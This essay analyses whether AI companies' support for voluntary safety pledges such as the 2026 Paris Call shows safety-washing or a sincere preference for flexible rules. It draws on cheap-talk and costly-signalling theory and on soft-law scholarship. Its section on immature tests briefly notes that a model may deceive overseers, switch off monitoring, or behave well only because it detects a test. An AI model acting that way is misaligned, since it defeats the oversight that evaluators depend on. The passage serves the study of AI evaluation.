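# How to tell AI safety-washing from a sincere preference for flexible rules

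## Why the same position can have two explanations

AI companies and governments have made many public promises about AI safety that no court or regulator can enforce. One of the most recent is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration of 9 November 2026 on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it at a meeting that French President Emmanuel Macron hosted in Paris and by video.

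Some of the actors that sign nonbinding commitments like this one also argue against laws requiring the same conduct. Two explanations fit both positions equally well. The actor may want a reputation for safety without doing what it takes to earn one, or it may want safety itself and expect rigid rules to be a poor way to achieve it. Either kind of actor would sign in Paris and oppose a statute at home, and the signature is close to what economists call cheap talk, a statement that is very easy to make whether or not the speaker means it. How close depends partly on what the signatories promised.

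### The wording of the Paris Call

In the full text of the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers of frontier models "commit" to some things and only "recognize" or "acknowledge" others.

| Verb | What developers attach to it | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | None |
| Commit | Support testing by qualified independent evaluators | "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and again "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements" |
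| Commit | Build fail-safe mechanisms to shut models down, including during training and internal use | Only for operations "within their control" |
| Are committed | Work on a clear governance structure with independent oversight | The promise is to work on it |
| Acknowledge | The risk that users strip out a model's safeguards | While preserving the benefits of models whose weights anyone can download |
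| Recognize | The importance of continuous risk management, live monitoring, internal attack-testing and reporting lines that protect researchers | No promise to adopt them |

Recognizing the importance of live monitoring is only stating an opinion, so a company that does nothing about it next year will have broken no promise. The commitment on outside testing is worded more firmly but has less substance, because the developer alone decides what is appropriate. A company that already lets outsiders test its models could change nothing and still keep its word. The shutdown promise is the most demanding of the set because it covers models the public has not yet seen, but it has no deadline, no standard for showing that the mechanism works, and no condition under which a developer would have to use it.

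One clause uses stronger language and omits "where appropriate". It commits all the signatories to "strict compliance" with the safety standards that national authorities establish or recognize, under the oversight of those authorities and with independent third-party evaluation. Its effect varies by country. Where an authority has set no standards, the clause requires nothing, and where the standards are already law, it repeats a duty that companies already have. It adds most where an authority has endorsed a standard without making it compulsory.

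In the heading on information sharing, the signatories say they are committed to reporting and early-warning systems, but in the text below it they only recognize the value of better reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Governments recognize a need for laws that determine who is responsible for large-scale damage. Their clearest promise is to give whistleblowers secure channels for raising concerns without retaliation.

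Published lists of the signatories differ. The Canadian government's official list, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), carries the date 9 November 2026 and has these names:

- **States:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.
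- **Civil society:** LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri.

*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the same six states and ten companies. The Dutch ministry's list, published a day after the Canadian one, has nine states and nine companies. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and leaves out Sakana AI. According to the Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026), exactly those nine states took part in the meeting at the level of head of state or government, so the ministry probably confused attendance with signature. *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called for closer international cooperation but did not sign the closing document. The list of six states is therefore more reliable for 9 November, though the declaration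 remained open to new endorsements.

The wording of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) differs slightly between versions. In the Dutch and Élysée versions, the signatories call for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Canadian version lacks the word "verification".

The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Stanciuc also points out that the signatories set no shared risk limits, meaning levels of danger at which they would all agree to stop. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power. CeSIA's earlier *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* argues that actors will sooner or later abandon, circumvent or ignore voluntary principles, and that an international agency modelled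 on the nuclear one should set common red lines and verify that countries implement them.

### Binding and nonbinding as matters of degree

The phrase "lacks teeth" can refer to several distinct properties. The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal describe international agreements along three dimensions. Obligation is the degree to which the parties are legally bound. Precision is how exactly the rules define the conduct they require. Delegation is how much authority the parties give a third party, such as a court or an inspectorate, to interpret the rules, check compliance and settle disputes. Fully hard law scores high on all three, and an agreement becomes softer as it drops on any of them.

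The Paris Call ranks near the bottom on obligation. The signatories use the word "commit", but nobody ratifies anything and a breach has no legal consequence. Very little therefore depends on whether Sierra Leone signed in Paris, which is why there is confusion over the signatories. A treaty normally has a depositary, a government or organisation that keeps the authentic text and the list of parties, because legal duties depend on both.

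The clauses vary in precision. "Fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations" describes a recognisable piece of engineering. "Disclose known risks" doesn't specify to whom, when or in how much detail, and the clauses that use "appropriate" hardly define what conduct is required.

Abbott and Snidal rate delegation as low for a consultative body that helps members bargain, moderate for an organisation that gathers information and monitors the parties, and high for one that can adjudicate or act on its own authority. The Paris signatories see a role for an existing international network on AI measurement in making test methods comparable, and they may explore a further mechanism, which amounts to low delegation. The independent evaluators would come closest to being a monitor, but developers decide when to give them access.

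An American agreement from six weeks earlier shows that the dimensions can vary independently. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). President Trump called it "morally binding", which makes its level of obligation similar to the Paris Call's. But the companies also undertook to set up internal controls, work with an independent external auditor who would assess whether those controls function, and create a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). These terms are more precise than the Paris Call's about who does what, and they give an outsider a continuing role. The signatories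 also wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Google and Meta signed this accord but not the Paris one, so a company's absence from a single declaration is poor evidence that it rejects voluntary commitments.

Abbott and Snidal see soft law as a reasonable choice in its own right, rather than a failed attempt at hard law. It is easier to negotiate, leaves room to learn when nobody knows how a problem will develop, requires governments to give up less sovereignty, and lets parties with different interests compromise. On that view, honest actors will often choose it. Sceptics in the same field reply that many international agreements only record what the parties would have done anyway, and the Paris phrase about "existing practices and arrangements" can be read that way.

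None of the three dimensions measures how easily a rule can change. A legislature can impose a strict legal duty and let a regulator revise the duty's thresholds or definitions by a set procedure, without a new law. Such an adjustable binding rule is high on obligation but still flexible. Wanting rules to keep pace with the technology is therefore not, by itself, a reason to want them to be voluntary.

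### Safety-washing and sincere flexibility

Safety-washing means endorsing safety measures mainly for the reputation they bring, with no intention of bearing their cost. The word has a family history. Most accounts credit the environmentalist Jay Westerveld with coining "greenwashing" in 1986, in an essay about hotels that asked guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment while doing little else for it. In the late 2010s critics of the technology industry adapted the term to "ethics-washing", their charge against companies that published AI principles and appointed ethics boards in the hope of heading off regulation. "Safety-washing" followed in the early 2020s, as severe risks from AI took up more of the debate. (Some researchers also use it for work that makes models more capable in general and that its makers present as progress on safety, which is a separate complaint.)

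AI safety-washing is harder to prove than greenwashing. Greenwashing often consists of a claim about a product or a factory, which an investigator can compare with the facts. A safety commitment is mostly a promise about future conduct, so no fact can contradict it on the day it is signed. The definition of safety-washing also depends on intention, which can't be determined from the text alone. A company bent on avoiding costs would have asked for the hedges in the Paris Call, but so would a careful lawyer representing a company that fully intended to keep its commitments.

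The other explanation is sincere flexibility. Some people want the safety goal but prefer nonbinding or adjustable rules because they think rigid ones are likely to work badly. They give three main reasons.

- Tests for dangerous capabilities are immature, so a law that relied on them now would make developers satisfy measurements that may not track the danger.
- The technology changes faster than legislatures do, so definitions and thresholds written into a statute will soon cover the wrong systems.
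- Regulators do not yet have the staff, expertise or access to enforce such rules, so a binding duty would burden the companies that comply and miss the ones that do not.

### Sincerity, correctness and effect

People arguing about voluntary commitments often confuse three questions: whether the actor is sincere, whether its argument is correct, and whether the commitment does any good.

The owner of one of Westerveld's hotels may care only about the laundry bill, but guests who hang up their towels still save water. Similarly, a company might sign the Paris Call purely for publicity, then build the shutdown mechanism because not having one would be embarrassing, and end up with safer models. Sincerity doesn't guarantee good results either. A government can believe wholeheartedly in voluntary rules and still see every company ignore them.

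Whether an argument is correct does not depend on whether the person making it is sincere. If a cynical lobbyist argues that tests for dangerous capabilities are unreliable, the way to find out is to examine the tests. The lobbyist's financial interest is a reason to check the argument more carefully, but it does not refute it.

The three questions also call for different evidence. The best evidence of sincerity, if there is any, is what an actor does when safety becomes expensive. Whether the actor's position is correct depends on the state of the tests, the statutes and the regulators. Judging a commitment's effect requires comparing what the signatories did with what they would have done without it, which is usually the hardest thing to establish. CeSIA's criticism of voluntary principles concerns their effect, so it could be entirely right even if every signatory in Paris acted in good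 faith.

Treating a company or a government as a single "actor" is also a simplification, because each contains people who disagree. A company's safety researchers, lawyers and lobbyists can sincerely hold different views of the same bill, and its public position may be a compromise that nobody inside would fully defend. The Paris signatories evidently had such disagreements in mind when they wrote about protecting internal researchers and whistleblowers. Governments have ministries with competing aims, and the governments that support one declaration may not support the next. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, leaders from more than twenty countries supported the September 2026 Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, but France, the host in November, had stayed out of it.

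A single person can have mixed motives, too. A chief executive can worry about the risks, enjoy the good press, and fear a law that would help a competitor, all at once. The definition of safety-washing allows for this with the word "mainly", so wanting credit for a safety measure does not make someone a safety-washer. The test is whether the actor would still accept the burden of the measure after it stopped bringing credit. For most real companies and governments, the answer is probably neither a firm yes nor a firm no.

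## Why signing a voluntary commitment does not reveal the motive

A promise can carry information even when making it requires no sacrifice. *Cheap Talk*, by the economists Farrell and Rabin (1996), explains when this happens through the example of Sally, who wants to work at Rayco. Rayco has a demanding job that needs an able person and an undemanding job that an able person would do badly out of boredom. Sally knows how able she is, but Rayco doesn't. If a less able Sally would find the demanding job stressful and prefer the other, she can tell Rayco the truth, and Rayco has good reason to believe her because a lie would put her in a job she doesn't want.

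If the demanding job instead pays better and Rayco has trouble monitoring performance, Sally wants that job whatever her ability. She will say she has high ability even if she doesn't, so Rayco learns nothing from her claim.

Signing a voluntary safety pledge usually doesn't reveal a company's motive, because companies that intend to bear the cost of safety and companies that intend to avoid it both want regulators, customers and recruits to believe in their commitment. *Lecture 4* of an MIT game theory course (Wolitzky, 2024) gives the general result that if a speaker always wants the same response from the listener, messages that are free to send convey no information in any equilibrium. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examines the commitments that the White House secured from fifteen companies in 2023. The list of signatories would be the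 same whether all fifteen were sincere or none was.

Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. If both kinds of company always sign, the observer should still put the chance of sincerity at 50% after the company signs. If 95% of sincere companies and 90% of insincere ones sign, the chance rises to about 51%.

Real people are a little more honest than this theory assumes. In *Cheap Talk is Not Cheap*, Aghadadashli, Kirchsteiger and Legros ran an experiment in which cooperative and selfish players could send each other messages before they played. About half of the selfish players did not copy the promises of the cooperative ones, apparently because they disliked making promises they would break. So free messages did reveal something, and the cooperative players even earned more when messages were free than when they cost money. This finding may not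 apply well to companies, because lawyers and committees review a pledge before anyone signs it, and wording like the Paris Call's "recognize" lets a signatory avoid saying anything it would consider a lie.

A pledge can also do good without revealing anyone's motive. Farrell and Rabin discuss two hunters who earn 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, he gets 0 and the other gets 8 from the rabbits. A hunter who says "I plan to hunt stag" has reason to do it if the other believes him. But a hunter who plans to hunt rabbits also wants to be believed, because he would then get 8 instead of 7, so the statement doesn't reveal the plan. Farrell and Rabin suspect that such talk would help the hunters cooperate anyway. AI developers might be in a similar position if each would prefer to test for longer as long as its rivals did too, but talk would not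 help if each preferred to cut corners whatever its rivals did.

### A model with three quantities

A small model makes the problem precise. It has two actors, a strategic one who safety-washes and a sincere one who believes in flexible rules, and three quantities.

- **R** is the reputational gain from endorsing a rule.
- **L** is the profit that the strategic actor would lose by obeying the rule.
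- **E** is the harm that the sincere actor expects from a badly fitting rule, less any good it expects the rule to do. A test that measures the wrong thing, for example, could take safety staff away from more useful work. Ordinary spending on safety is not part of E, because the sincere actor would pay for that anyway.

Each actor endorses a proposal if R is greater than its own cost. A nonbinding pledge costs both actors almost nothing, so both sign. A rigid binding rule costs the sincere actor E and the strategic actor L, and if both amounts exceed R, both refuse. The model then predicts that an actor with either motive will sign the pledge and oppose the rule, so neither choice reveals the motive.

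The two diverge when E is below R and L is above R. An adjustable binding rule might meet both conditions. The numbers in the table are invented, in arbitrary units, and only illustrate the mechanism.

| Proposal | R | Sincere actor's cost | Sincere actor's net gain | Strategic actor's cost | Strategic actor's net gain | Who endorses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonbinding pledge | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | Both |
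| Rigid binding rule | 3 | E = 5 | −2 | L = 6 | −3 | Neither |
| Adjustable binding rule | 3 | E = 1 | 2 | L = 5 | −2 | Only the sincere actor |

Adjustability lowers E a lot because it addresses the sincere actor's objection. A regulator that can retire an obsolete test or move a threshold won't leave companies stuck with a bad rule for ten years. Adjustability lowers L only slightly, because a better-fitting rule wastes less money but still makes the strategic actor pay for safety, which it wanted to avoid. Whether real adjustable rules lower E this much depends on who can change them and how quickly.

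Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, analysed a closely related model. A state decides whether to pay an entry cost to join an institution such as the World Trade Organization. A second state then decides whether to cooperate with the first, which can keep its word or cheat. A reliable state gains more from honest cooperation than an unreliable one gains from cheating, even though both would face the same penalty for cheating.

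If the entry cost is above both of these gains, no state joins. If it is between them, only reliable states join. If it is below both, unreliable states join too, either always or some of the time, depending on how trusting the other members are. The logic is the same as in the R, E, L model, although Martin gives the two types the same entry cost and different gains, while that model gives them the same gain and different costs. Martin derives the hypothesis that institutions with no entry cost will have many members, who will often break their commitments.

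R also varies, because it depends on what the audience concludes. If the audience came to treat accepting the adjustable rule as proof of sincerity, accepting it would earn a better reputation, and R might rise from 3 to 5.5. The strategic actor, who loses 5 by accepting, would then accept too, and acceptance would no longer be proof. Acceptance can keep separating sincere actors from strategic ones only if L exceeds the value of a fully convincing reputation for safety.

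### How the separation can fail

Suppose the company decides how the rule adjusts, for example because it sits on the body that writes the standards or because the law lets each developer set its own thresholds. The strategic actor would then expect to remove the burdensome parts. If L falls from 5 to 1, both actors gain 2 by accepting, so their support does not distinguish them. The rule is formally binding but works like the Paris clauses that leave developers to decide what is appropriate.

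Distrust of the regulator causes the opposite failure. A sincere company may fear that officials will adjust the rule badly, for example by tightening it after an unrelated scandal, or never adjust it at all. Its E then stays near 5 despite the adjustment clause, and it refuses the rule, as the strategic actor does. Refusing an adjustable rule therefore doesn't prove safety-washing. It helps to ask whether the company would accept the same duty if somebody else did the adjusting. A more trusted body lowers E for a company whose real worry is the regulator, but not for one that objects to the expense, as long as the company doesn't control the new body.

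In the model, a strategic company can also support a binding law that a sincere company opposes. This could happen with a rule that demands a lot of paperwork but does little for safety. A strategic company with a large compliance department might put L at 2 and support the rule, while a sincere company that expects the paperwork to crowd out real testing puts E at 5 and opposes it. If the rule would burden smaller rivals more, the strategic company's L might even be negative. A company's position on a binding law therefore does not show whether it is acting in good faith.

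Costs also differ for reasons unrelated to motive. Martin cites research by Jana von Stein on Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, under which states promise to avoid certain restrictions on currency and payments. Von Stein found that the article screened out states that would have struggled to comply and did little to constrain those that joined. Similarly, a developer that already employs a large testing team has a low L for any rule about testing, even if it endorses the rule for cynical reasons. Its acceptance shows that compliance is easy for it, so the informative cases are those in which compliance would be burdensome.

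### Four kinds of costly signal

Supporting an adjustable rule is an example of a costly signal, an act whose burden would deter an insincere actor. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, by the political scientist Fearon (1997), distinguishes two ways for a leader to send one: tying hands, by creating a penalty that applies only if the leader later backs down, and sinking costs, by paying now for something like moving troops. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) credits tying hands, the older idea, to the economist Thomas Schelling in the 1950s.

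Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that Fearon's two kinds of costly signal differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the sender's later conduct changes it. Combining these two distinctions gives four kinds of signal. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied all four to AI and is the source of the examples here.

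| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Effect of later conduct | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | The sender pays only for breaking the promise | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk | At once | None | A large investment in testing facilities |
| Installment | Later, often repeatedly | None | Continuing to account for how data centres use AI chips |
| Reducible | At once | The sender can offset the cost by keeping the promise | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

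A public commitment is free to make, so it can be a costly signal only if the signatory expects to lose something by breaking it. Take the strategic actor again, with R at 3 and L at 6, and suppose that a known breach would damage its reputation by 4. If outsiders would notice half of all breaches, the expected penalty is 2, so the company signs, breaks the promise and comes out 1 ahead. If they would notice nine breaches in ten, the expected penalty is 3.6, and signing in bad faith would leave it 0.6 worse off. A pledge therefore ties a company's hands when its wording is precise and somebody checks compliance, while a vague pledge that nobody monitors is cheap talk. In the Paris Call, the promise to disclose known risks could tie a developer's hands a little, because a leaked document might expose a breach, but the clauses that only "recognize" something can't.

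Sunk-cost signals are harder to find than the theory suggests. Altman and Quek (2024), in *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?*, reviewed the examples in the mainstream international relations literature and found almost no clear case of a state spending money only to signal its resolve. States prefer to spend on things that would help them anyway, such as improving their chances in a war. AI companies presumably have the same preference. A testing facility makes products more reliable and reassures business customers, so a company with no interest in safety for its own sake might build one. Only the part of the spending with no commercial return is evidence of motive, and outsiders can rarely tell how large that part is.

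Delaying a product is an installment cost, since the company loses sales for as long as it waits. In its case study of language models, the CSET report put in this category Anthropic's early decision to hold back its Claude model until another firm had released a similarly capable one. The report, co-written by Helen Toner, who was then on OpenAI's board, judged that OpenAI's published risk assessment of GPT-4 had done less to signal a commitment to safety, because the successful launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. That judgment shows how much a signal depends on the sender's other conduct.

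In a newer and larger case, from April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page account of its most capable model to date, Claude Mythos Preview, but withheld the model from the public because of its hacking abilities, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. Selected technology partners got access so that they could strengthen their defences before similar models spread. If a general release would have been very profitable, the company gave up a lot of money, and a strategic actor would probably have released the model. But the risk of lawsuits, good terms from the partners or the publicity value of a model too dangerous to sell would each make the loss smaller, and nobody outside the company knows the net figure.

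A reducible cost is paid up front but offset later if the signaler follows through. One of Quek's illustrations is packing a suitcase before threatening to move out. Someone who means it would have to pack anyway, so the effort is wasted only if the threat is empty. Similarly, a developer that pays early for research into interpretable models makes it cheaper to keep a later promise to inspect them. A developer that never meant to inspect them gets less back, though it may still find the research useful for its products.

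All four kinds share a weakness. Even a perfect separating test reveals an actor's motive only at the time of the test. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which examines whether the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to crush its rivals, describes two ways this can matter. The temptation to break a promise may grow far beyond the cost of the original signal, and an aggressive actor can wait for that to happen. The sender may also change, because new people take charge or the same people come to want different things. Both problems apply to companies. An L of 5 this year could be 50 once a model brings in far more revenue, and a board that signed sincerely may have different members by then.

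### Whether observers respond to the cost

The theory also holds only if the audience draws the right conclusion. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek, 2016) tested this in three controlled experiments, including games with incentives played online and in a laboratory. A sender could make a threat and pay a sunk cost to back it up, and a receiver chose whether to give way. Quek randomly gave some senders a stronger motive to carry out the threat (high resolve).

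As the theory predicts, senders with high resolve were more likely to pay. But contrary to the senders' expectations, receivers were about equally likely to back down whether or not the sender had paid. Free threats worked surprisingly well, deterring 51% of receivers online and 56% in the laboratory.

The sunk cost in those games was only 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, so Quek's later study varied it. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read about a country that threatened war over territory, and each saw one kind of signal at one of three costs. They then rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). These are the average ratings.

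| Kind of cost | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For sunk, tied-hands and installment costs, a small cost made the threat no more credible than no cost did. The averages were slightly lower with a small cost, but by no more than chance could explain. A large cost raised credibility when it was sunk or tied the sender's hands. For installment costs, the difference between no cost and a large cost was too small to be statistically reliable, which suggests that people discount future costs. Only reducible costs made the threat more credible with each increase in cost.

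If audiences treat AI companies the same way, modest safety spending will earn a company little trust, and the gradual cost of delaying a product will earn less trust than it should. The comparison is loose, because the participants were judging a threat of war between imaginary countries and Quek told them exactly what the signal cost. People who read about a company's safety programme seldom know its cost, so they may respond even less.

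Expensive signals don't always predict behavior better than cheap ones. LEVYNA, a Czech research laboratory, ran three experiments with more than 2,200 people on how people signal that they are willing to cooperate. Under time pressure, expensive signals separated cooperative people from selfish ones more clearly, but they did not consistently predict who would cooperate later. When people had time to think, the cooperative ones tended to choose cheap signals, and those predicted cooperation more reliably.

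An audience that overlooks costs also changes what a sincere actor will do. The invented example treats each proposal separately. Suppose instead that a company must choose between the nonbinding pledge and the adjustable rule, and that the audience gives it 3 points of reputation for either one. The sincere company nets 3 points from the pledge and 2 from the rule, so it signs the pledge, as the strategic company does.

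## The argument that AI tests and standards are not ready

Immature tests are one reason a sincere actor might expect a rigid rule to do harm. Developers would put their effort into passing a test that misses the danger, and the public would get a certificate that means little.

### What a binding rule needs

Drink-driving law has what such a rule needs. Everyone agrees that alcohol is a hazard because it slows a driver's reactions. Police can test for alcohol, English law sets a threshold of 80 milligrams per 100 millilitres of blood, and two laboratories that analyse the same sample will get nearly the same result. Without a threshold, lawyers would argue in every trial about how drunk is too drunk, and if laboratories disagreed, a driver's guilt could depend on where the police sent the sample.

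AI law has much less to build on. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, Khan (2026) examined what it would take to make each provision of OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law work. Under the blueprint, developers would evaluate their models for severe risks, and the most capable models would also go to a government testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), before release. Khan found that OpenAI never defined "severe risk", although the duties on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term.

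Khan argues that cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks all lack agreed methods of evaluation. The gap is widest, according to Khan, for loss of control and for recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up the development of AI), neither of which has any accepted measurement.

Hacking is the easiest of these to test, because an evaluator can give a model a copy of a vulnerable computer system and see whether it breaks in. But the result depends on the tools, time and number of attempts the evaluator allows, so two evaluators can reach different conclusions about the same model. Developers also have no common threshold for what is too dangerous to release. Anthropic used its own judgment when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities, and another developer might have released the same model.

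An AI model might help someone make a biological weapon they couldn't make otherwise. Nobody can test this directly, because that would mean letting someone try. Evaluators instead use substitutes such as exam questions or harmless laboratory tasks, and then have to argue about how well a good score predicts that a model could help someone make a weapon.

Nearly everything a standard would need is missing for loss of control. Evaluators can stage a situation and see whether a model deceives its overseers or switches off monitoring, but a model may behave well only because it detects the test. Nobody knows what score would be safe, or which kinds of bad behaviour in a test predict a disaster outside it.

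So the argument is strong against a law that sets a pass mark for loss of control, weaker against one that sets a pass mark for hacking, and has little force against a law that requires developers to publish the tests they ran and the results. Khan thinks Congress could set up the transparency part of the blueprint soonest, because published company frameworks, California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice already offer templates.

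### When a softer rule is worth more

Honest parties might prefer a nonbinding rule even if a binding one would improve compliance. *International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) calls the reason loss avoidance. If a company breaks an ordinary contract, a court can order it to pay damages, and the other side gains what the company loses. A state that breaks a treaty loses some of its reputation for keeping promises, but nobody else gains from that loss. Its partners may also retaliate, for example with tariffs, which hurt both sides. Sanctions between states therefore leave the parties jointly worse off.

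A treaty is a more solemn promise than a nonbinding accord, so the parties lose more when one of them breaks it. The prospect of that loss deters some breaches, but not all. Guzman and Meyer divide the possible futures into three groups. In some, the parties comply whether or not the agreement is binding, so its form makes no difference. In others, they comply only if it is binding, so a treaty is better. In the rest, someone breaks the agreement even if it is binding, and the parties would have lost less with a nonbinding accord.

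The parties do better with a binding rule when *d* × *G* is greater than *b* × *S*. Here *d* is the number of cases in which only a binding rule secures compliance, and *G* is the joint gain from each breach deterred. *b* is the number of cases in which a breach happens whether or not the rule is binding, and *S* is the extra joint loss from each of those breaches when the rule is binding.

Guzman and Meyer's theory extends easily to faulty tests, though they do not discuss them. A developer that takes every reasonable precaution may still fail because an evaluator used unusual settings or the standard was ambiguous. No penalty can deter a breach that nobody chose, so such accidents raise *b*. They also lower *d*, because taking care is less worthwhile if it doesn't reliably protect the developer from punishment. The figures below are invented, with *G* at 5 and *S* at 4.

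| Out of 100 cases | Good test | Poor test |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance under either kind of rule | 70 | 50 |
| Compliance only if the rule binds (*d*) | 20 | 15 |
| Breach even if the rule binds (*b*) | 10 | 35 |
| Gain from deterrence (*d* × *G*) | 100 | 75 |
| Extra loss from breaches (*b* × *S*) | 40 | 140 |
| Better choice for the parties | Binding | Nonbinding |

This is a respectable argument for soft rules while tests are poor, and people can make it in good faith. But it is less convincing for AI than it looks. Within one country, a fine moves money from a company to the treasury, so it is more like contract damages than a trade war, although legal fees and delayed products are still real losses. The theory also counts only what the parties gain and lose, and many of the people a dangerous model could hurt are not parties. Including them might raise *G* from 5 to 500. The binding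 rule would then be much better even with the poor test, as long as the test catches some of the dangerous conduct.

The parties can also reduce *S* while keeping the rule binding. A law could allow a second test after a failure, begin with warnings, or protect developers that used the best method available at the time. Like adjustable rules, these changes should persuade an actor worried about accidental breaches more readily than one that objects to the cost of complying.

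### Voluntary first, binding later

Poor tests may improve with practice, which is a reason to begin with voluntary rules and make them law later. Wildeford makes this case in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written from the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025. Companies first write internal policies, which governments and companies then turn into joint commitments. The practices that work become normal in the industry, and legislators write them into law if too few companies follow them or if they fall short. Aviation developed this way, as airlines adopted safety practices through industry associations and federal rules later built on them.

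This lets legislators see whether a requirement works before they impose it. As a warning about getting this wrong, Wildeford cites an American environmental law, the National Environmental Policy Act, whose reviews can take more than four or five years and have held up clean energy projects. Voluntary practice can also gain some legal force before any statute exists. A court deciding whether a company was negligent often looks at what similar companies do, so a developer that skips a common safety practice may find it harder to defend itself.

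One objection is that nothing in this sequence guarantees the last step, and Wildeford provides much of the support for it. A company can withdraw from a voluntary commitment at any time, and one that keeps its commitments may lose ground to rivals that don't. AI may not have the decades that aviation had to develop its rules. People also have to survive a failure to learn from it. Pennsylvania passed its first dam safety law after the Austin Dam collapse killed 78 people in 1911, but the worst AI accident might leave nobody alive to pass a law. Wildeford concludes that voluntary commitments are a good start and will probably have to become binding.

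The companies whose experience would justify a law are also the ones that would have to obey it. If they publish little about how their tests perform, legislators will be no better informed in five years, and the argument that it is too early for a law will be as strong as it is now. Support for voluntary rules as a first stage is therefore weak evidence about the speaker's motive unless the speaker names a date or a result after which they would accept a law. The White House accord of September 2026, whose signatories thought that codifying its steps "may make sense", includes neither.

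### How the two motives would come apart

An actor that sincerely objects to immature tests wants something specific to change, so it should be able to name the missing test. "Evaluations are immature" could be used to oppose any law at any time, but later work can settle a claim such as "two laboratories cannot reproduce each other's results on biological risk." The actor should also put money, staff or access to its models into building the test, and say in advance what result would change its mind. Saying this in advance is the most useful of these steps, because the actor does it before knowing whether the result will be convenient.

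A sincere company should also accept duties that need no new test. It can report a serious incident or refrain from retaliating against a whistleblower without measuring how dangerous its model is. Khan rates whistleblower protection among the easiest provisions to legislate because American law has established templates for it. Such duties still need definitions. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, but Khan points out that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. A sincere company might object to a vague reporting duty, but it could propose a better trigger, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

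A strategic actor objects to the cost of compliance, which a better test doesn't reduce and may increase by catching more violations. Once the missing test exists, the actor will need another objection. A new objection doesn't prove bad faith, since difficult projects do run into one real problem after another. It is more suspicious if the actor never mentioned the new problem until the old one was solved.

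OpenAI's blueprint does fairly well by these standards. OpenAI identified measurements that do not exist, asked for a public body to develop them, and accepted audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection in the meantime. Its position on preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws, is more doubtful. Khan warns that Congress could override working state laws years before the federal tests are ready. OpenAI wrote that preemption should come with the federal framework "in place", which could mean either enacted or working. A developer worried about readiness should readily accept the second meaning.

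A company's help in building the tests is also an ambiguous sign of sincerity. Under the blueprint, CAISI would develop its methods with developers and rely partly on measurements they supply. Some of this is unavoidable because the companies have much of the expertise, but it would let them influence what counts as dangerous. Khan proposes publishing the methods, having independent people validate them and giving the public body the final say. A company's willingness to help on those terms is better evidence of sincerity than a general offer to help.

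Eight days after OpenAI proposed a testing regime, Anthropic proposed one in which the government could block or reverse the release of models that fail. OpenAI's proposal gives CAISI no such power. Both companies had the same immature tests available, so the tests' immaturity can't by itself explain why only Anthropic proposed giving the government this power.

### The EU's postponement of its AI Act

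The European Union has already argued that standards were not ready when it delayed the AI Act's binding rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. These rules mostly address different risks from those of frontier models, but the argument for waiting is the same.

The Act sets general requirements and leaves the detail to technical standards. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Once the Commission has approved a standard and published its reference, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the Act. Without a standard, a company has to work out for itself what the law means by, for example, an acceptable risk.

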